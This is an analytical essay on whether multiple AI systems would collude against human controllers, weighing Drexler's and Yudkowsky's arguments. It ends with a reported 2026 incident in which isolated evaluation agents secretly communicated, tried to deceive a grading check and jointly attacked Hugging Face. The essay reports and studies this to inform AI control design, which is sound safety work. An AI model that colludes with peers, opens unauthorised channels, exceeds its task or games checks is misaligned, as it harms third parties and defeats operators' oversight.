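*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) considers systems that answer questions far better than any person. People don't trust any one of them, so they have some systems propose answers and others look for faults. Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder if there are many systems, if one defector can expose it, and if the systems have different histories and opposed objectives. It also becomes harder if each system decides only once, cannot see most of what the others do, and knows little about the situation they share. In 2022 he added limits on communication to this list.

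He thinks developers would often choose such a design anyway, because varied systems produce better answers and varied critics catch more mistakes. It is also normal to use a fixed system that keeps no memory of earlier tasks and receives only the information the current task requires.

In the reporting game, adding controllers can make collusion much harder. Suppose there are 20 controllers, and a single report from any of them exposes them all. The payoffs are as before, but collusion now depends on 19 others staying silent instead of one. Staying silent is worthwhile for a controller only if it raises the chance that all 19 others stay silent by at least 33 percentage points. Even if reporting guaranteed that another controller would also report, each of the 19 would have to be about 94% likely to stay silent when this controller did, assuming they chose independently. With only two controllers,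 the other would have to be about 33% likely to stay silent.

But copies of one model do not choose independently. If the 19 others always act alike, they count as a single partner, and the requirement falls back to 33%. Drexler accepts this and says designers should sometimes treat several copies as one source of information.

Relying on a single objection can also cause false alarms. If 20 independent critics each object wrongly to 5% of sound answers, about 64% of sound answers will draw at least one false objection. People would then need some way to tell which objections were right.

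Drexler's proposal fits a panel of advisers better than a pair of controllers. A and B meet few of his conditions, because there are only two of them, they run neighbouring plants for years, and each may be able to see when the other has reported it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In a 2022 online reply to Drexler, Yudkowsky imagined 20 systems much more intelligent than people. His argument has four premises.

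1. All the systems do better by their own goals if they cooperate with one another than if they all defect.
2. Each system can model the others well enough to cooperate on the condition that they probably will too.
3. People cannot model the systems well enough to take part in the arrangement.
4. People cannot arrange circumstances that would make the systems defect, because the systems would see through the attempt.

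It follows that the systems would cooperate with one another and leave people out. Yudkowsky stressed that they would not need an ingenious plan, since each could imagine a range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if their expected cooperation was above some threshold. This resembles the conditional cooperation of programs that prove or simulate what a partner will do, but it requires only a good estimate.

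Drexler objected that the two sides have different burdens of proof. Someone who rejects every design with several systems has to show that all such groups would collude, while Drexler has to show only that some would not. He asked for an argument with explicit assumptions. In the 2019 report, he had already quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that the usual case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions".

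Yudkowsky agreed that nobody was likely to produce a formal proof, and that some possible set of 20 superintelligent systems would include a defector. But he doubted that people could find such a set with present training methods, which adjust vast numbers of weights without showing people what goals the resulting system will pursue. Both points seem right. A safe group might exist, so it is worth looking for one, but operators would need evidence that they had found it.

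Yudkowsky also conceded that people might be able to keep fairly weak general systems from cooperating. He asked what those systems could do to protect the world from stronger ones that someone else might build six months later. Drexler answered that they could help with engineering, planning and tests of defences, so that people had strong protections in place before stronger systems arrived.

This concession matters more for a power network than for their dispute. The operators need controllers that run the plants well, which need not be the most capable systems available. If weaker controllers are good enough, the operators can avoid the case that Yudkowsky considers hopeless.

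### Rivals that would still share a prize

One objection to the first premise is that the systems would be each other's enemies. Systems with unrelated long-term goals might all want the same land, energy and computers, and the others could not use whatever one took. Any alliance would then last only until one member could overpower the others.

Systems with conflicting goals can still gain by colluding against people. Suppose two systems each value sole control of some resource at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If people keep the resource, both systems get 0. If the systems take it together and toss a coin for it, each can expect 0.5, so both prefer the coin toss to leaving the resource with people.

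The objection works only if the systems' goals are almost exactly opposed. Suppose a system's own victory is worth 1 to it, its rival's victory is worth -1, and leaving people in control is worth 0. The coin toss is then worth 0 on average, so the systems gain nothing by colluding, and any risk or loss involved would make colluding worse than leaving people in control. Yudkowsky accepted that one of two such systems might defect, but thought that creating them would take far more control over goals than anyone has. Training one controller to minimise exactly what another maximises would also be dangerous if people shared the second controller's goal.

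Critics of the argument reply that people are a third party with whom either system, A or B, could ally. Suppose any two of the three parties could shut out the third. If A and B plan to take half each, people could offer A 60% and keep 40%. B could then offer A 70%. Whoever is left out can always offer a member of the alliance a larger share, so no alliance is stable, including one between the two systems. The systems would have a lasting advantage only if they could make and keep agreements with each other more easily than with people.

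Operators might also make the first premise false by rewarding reports. If every report in the reporting game brought an extra reward worth more than 2, each controller would do better if both reported than if both stayed silent. But the operators would have to know what the controllers value and be able to supply enough of it. A reward that large could also give the controllers a reason to commit breaches so they have something to report.

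Preventing collusion would not necessarily protect people from AI systems more capable than they are. European states fought one another over colonies while taking land from the people who lived there.

### Whether better reasoners reason alike

Yudkowsky's second premise is harder to defend if the systems are very different and cannot read each other's code. One defence is that capable reasoners converge, because a better reasoner will more often find the action most likely to achieve a given goal in a given situation. As systems improve, they should therefore reason more alike, whatever their origins. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and would treat its own choice as evidence about theirs.

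If this were true, neither varying the models nor keeping them apart would stop them from becoming alike.

But agreement about the facts does not guarantee cooperation. Two reasoners may agree on every probability in a Prisoner's Dilemma and still choose differently if one uses evidential decision theory and the other uses causal decision theory. If all highly capable systems came to use causal decision theory, they would predict one another accurately and still report rather than cooperate.

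Defenders of convergence answer that betraying one's partners must be a bad rule, because every other good reasoner would adopt it too and they would all lose. This assumes that a system should treat the others' choices as tied to its own, which a causal reasoner denies.

Causal reasoners that interact for only a single round could still collude if each could detect how the other decides. Restricting that knowledge might therefore prevent collusion even if the reasoners are extremely capable.

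Nobody knows which kind of reasoning more capable systems will favour. Current language models give operators some cause for concern, since most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated with partners they believed to be similar. But the tests were simple games with partners described in a single sentence, so they are weak evidence of how very capable systems would act when much more was at stake.

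Convergence also depends on the systems having enough time and computing power to find the best action. Systems that use different shortcuts might still differ on hard problems, including predicting each other. They could also have different goals and information, and Drexler's design would hide some of both. But collusion does not require perfect prediction.

### Whether people could join the arrangement

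Yudkowsky says people would be left out because they could not tell whether a system would keep its side of a bargain. If they could tell, he argues, they would not need a group of mutually suspicious systems, because they could bargain with a single system or build one they knew would cooperate.

This seems too strong for the reporting game. To reward A for a report, the operators only need to check that it is true, for instance by testing the plant that A says B is holding back. They do not need to predict what A will do in every situation. A also has to believe that the operators will give the reward, but a highly capable system should find it easier to predict people than people would find it to predict the system.

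The argument is stronger where people cannot check the result. If one system says that another's reactor design contains a subtle flaw, and a third disagrees, the operators may have no way to tell which is right. Rewarding reports would then encourage systems to make convincing ones, whether or not they were true.

Some critics hope that a few of the systems would partly share people's aims. Those systems might prefer an alliance with people, and their differing flaws might partly cancel out. Such an alliance could leave people better off than one with no sympathetic members, but people would not necessarily be in control. The alliance also depends on some of the training having worked, whereas Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems whose training has failed.

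People could also be left out simply because they communicate slowly. Two systems might exchange thousands of proposals between meetings with their operators. By the time people made an offer, the systems could already have discussed it and agreed on a better one. This requires only a fast channel, not an unusual decision theory, so cutting the channel would be a direct remedy. But that would be difficult for systems that work over the internet, where many companies want to use them.

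### Whether the systems would see through a restriction

A controller may understand a restriction perfectly and still be unable to get around it. If the operators never give controller A the logs of controller B's actions, A may work out that the logs exist and why it cannot have them, but not what they contain. Withholding information works less well when the controllers resemble each other, because a copy already has the relevant information about its partner.

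Drexler considers the worst case, in which a nearly isolated system infers a great deal about the world from very little information. It might conclude that other systems like it exist and that all of them would collude for the same reasons. He argues that a system that capable would also infer that systems unlike it exist, including critics whose job is to expose deception, and would recognise that collusion is risky.

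Drexler's reply works if the critics really are different and would object. A system that believed in convergence might expect even the critics to collude. The reply therefore supports using varied critics, but it cannot by itself show that any particular group is varied enough.

Testing might help establish whether the restrictions would hold. Drexler suggested in the 2022 exchange that operators could repeatedly run a stored copy of a system from the same starting point while changing what it sees. A system that cannot tell a test from real use cannot safely wait for real use to deceive people. Such tests are easier to arrange for a system that answers isolated questions than for A and B, because a convincing test of A and B would have to simulate a whole region's power network for days.

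Yudkowsky would prefer a more drastic restriction, a single system that thinks only about one engineering problem and never about people, AI systems or any other minds. If it began to think about them, an alarm would sound and the developers would have to abandon the whole line of research rather than just delete the thought. He still expected this to fail, but thought it less dangerous than having AI systems look for one another's deceptions, because those systems have to become good at thinking about deception.

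The duty to report has a drawback, because A can recognise B's breaches only if it learns something about how B behaves and what B might conceal, which could also help A collude with B. Measuring each plant's capacity with an automatic meter would not require this knowledge.

Drexler is less worried about what a system knows. His example is machine translation, which benefits from broad knowledge of history, science and human motives but only turns one text into another. He leaves open how many other tasks are like this. Running a power network seems less likely to be one of them, because a controller's actions change the situation it faces next.

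### Large groups and unrestricted pairs

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, agrees with Drexler that people could make collusion very unlikely, but only with careful design and a large group of systems. He sides with Yudkowsky on the case of two systems without restrictions, where he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as they become more capable. His example is AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right.

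The calculation for 20 controllers gives this view some support, because each additional independent partner makes it harder to rely on every controller staying silent. But a large group of copies would not be much better than a pair, so the controllers' design matters as much as their number. A and B are a pair, but they are restricted. By Dalrymple's account, their operators would have more reason to trust those restrictions while the controllers remained fairly weak.

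Dalrymple also favours methods in which the AI systems affect how fast an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. Branch and bound, for example, searches through possible plans and discards a group of them once it has proved that none can beat the best plan found so far. An AI system can suggest where to look first. If the suggestion is bad, the search takes longer, but a completed search still finds the best plan.

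Operators could use this method to decide which plants to run, and collusion over the suggestions would then do little damage. The method would not protect them against false data. If A and B both understated what their plants could produce, the search would find the best plan for the false figures, which might not be the best plan for the real plants.

### About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated

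The dispute has so far been mostly theoretical, but an incident in July 2026 tested whether an intended separation would hold. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

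According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Staff linked unusual activity to a message board on 27 June but decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July the company took the affected system offline and restricted its replacement. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate. The separation failed partly because people did not recognise how serious the June warning was.

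The agents seemed delighted to find one another. One wrote in its private reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Another thought there might be hundreds of agents working in parallel, some on the same task, and decided to make use of them. When one agent met a newcomer with the same task and more time left, it handed over its notes so the newcomer could continue the work.

Among the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. When peers were running out of time, some agents recruited them for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but this did not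 stop the others.

Training may have encouraged this conduct. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents had learned during training to use improvised channels, and says that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. If operators cut a channel after training, the controllers may therefore have already learned to look for a new one.

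The incident weakens one of Drexler's explicit assumptions, that developers can control what information reaches a system during its development and use. OpenAI meant to control this information and failed, even though its models were not superintelligent. The incident also makes Yudkowsky's concession about weaker systems look less reassuring, at least where those systems can find a way to communicate.

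The Hugging Face incident does not test the rest of Drexler's design. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's public model. Many ran for days, could see each other's messages and faced the same obstacle. None was assigned to expose the others. These are close to the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier.

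The agents were also not in a Prisoner's Dilemma over whether to report one another. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended, so they shared an interest in finding a way to cheat. OpenAI calculated that no model had ever solved 22% of the tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks may have stayed away because they had less reason to look for help. If so, the separation was weaker than the number of participants suggests.

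The case is also poor evidence of mutual prediction. The agents coordinated by writing to one another, dividing up the work and sometimes arguing over it, so they did not have to infer what the others would do. They often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense alone. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks. Similarity may therefore help agents communicate, but this does not show that they could have cooperated without messages.

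The agents did not fully understand their circumstances either. They worked hard to deceive a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI was not running that check. Systems that people cannot fool might have noticed its absence. These agents did a great deal of harm even though they were mistaken about what they would gain.

There is little sign that the agents shared a hostile goal. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. They caused harm because they were trying to pass a test and disregarded whom they damaged. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

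OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later test by the company, giving the models ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to break into systems during this evaluation more than a hundredfold. This suggests that ordinary safeguards matter a lot for present models, although OpenAI was assessing its own product and the test did not reproduce a group of agents that had already found one another.

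The investigators had a problem similar to the operators'. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were instances of the same model. They did not catch it lying, but Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them, partly because reading about agents that colluded might have made it more likely to collude.
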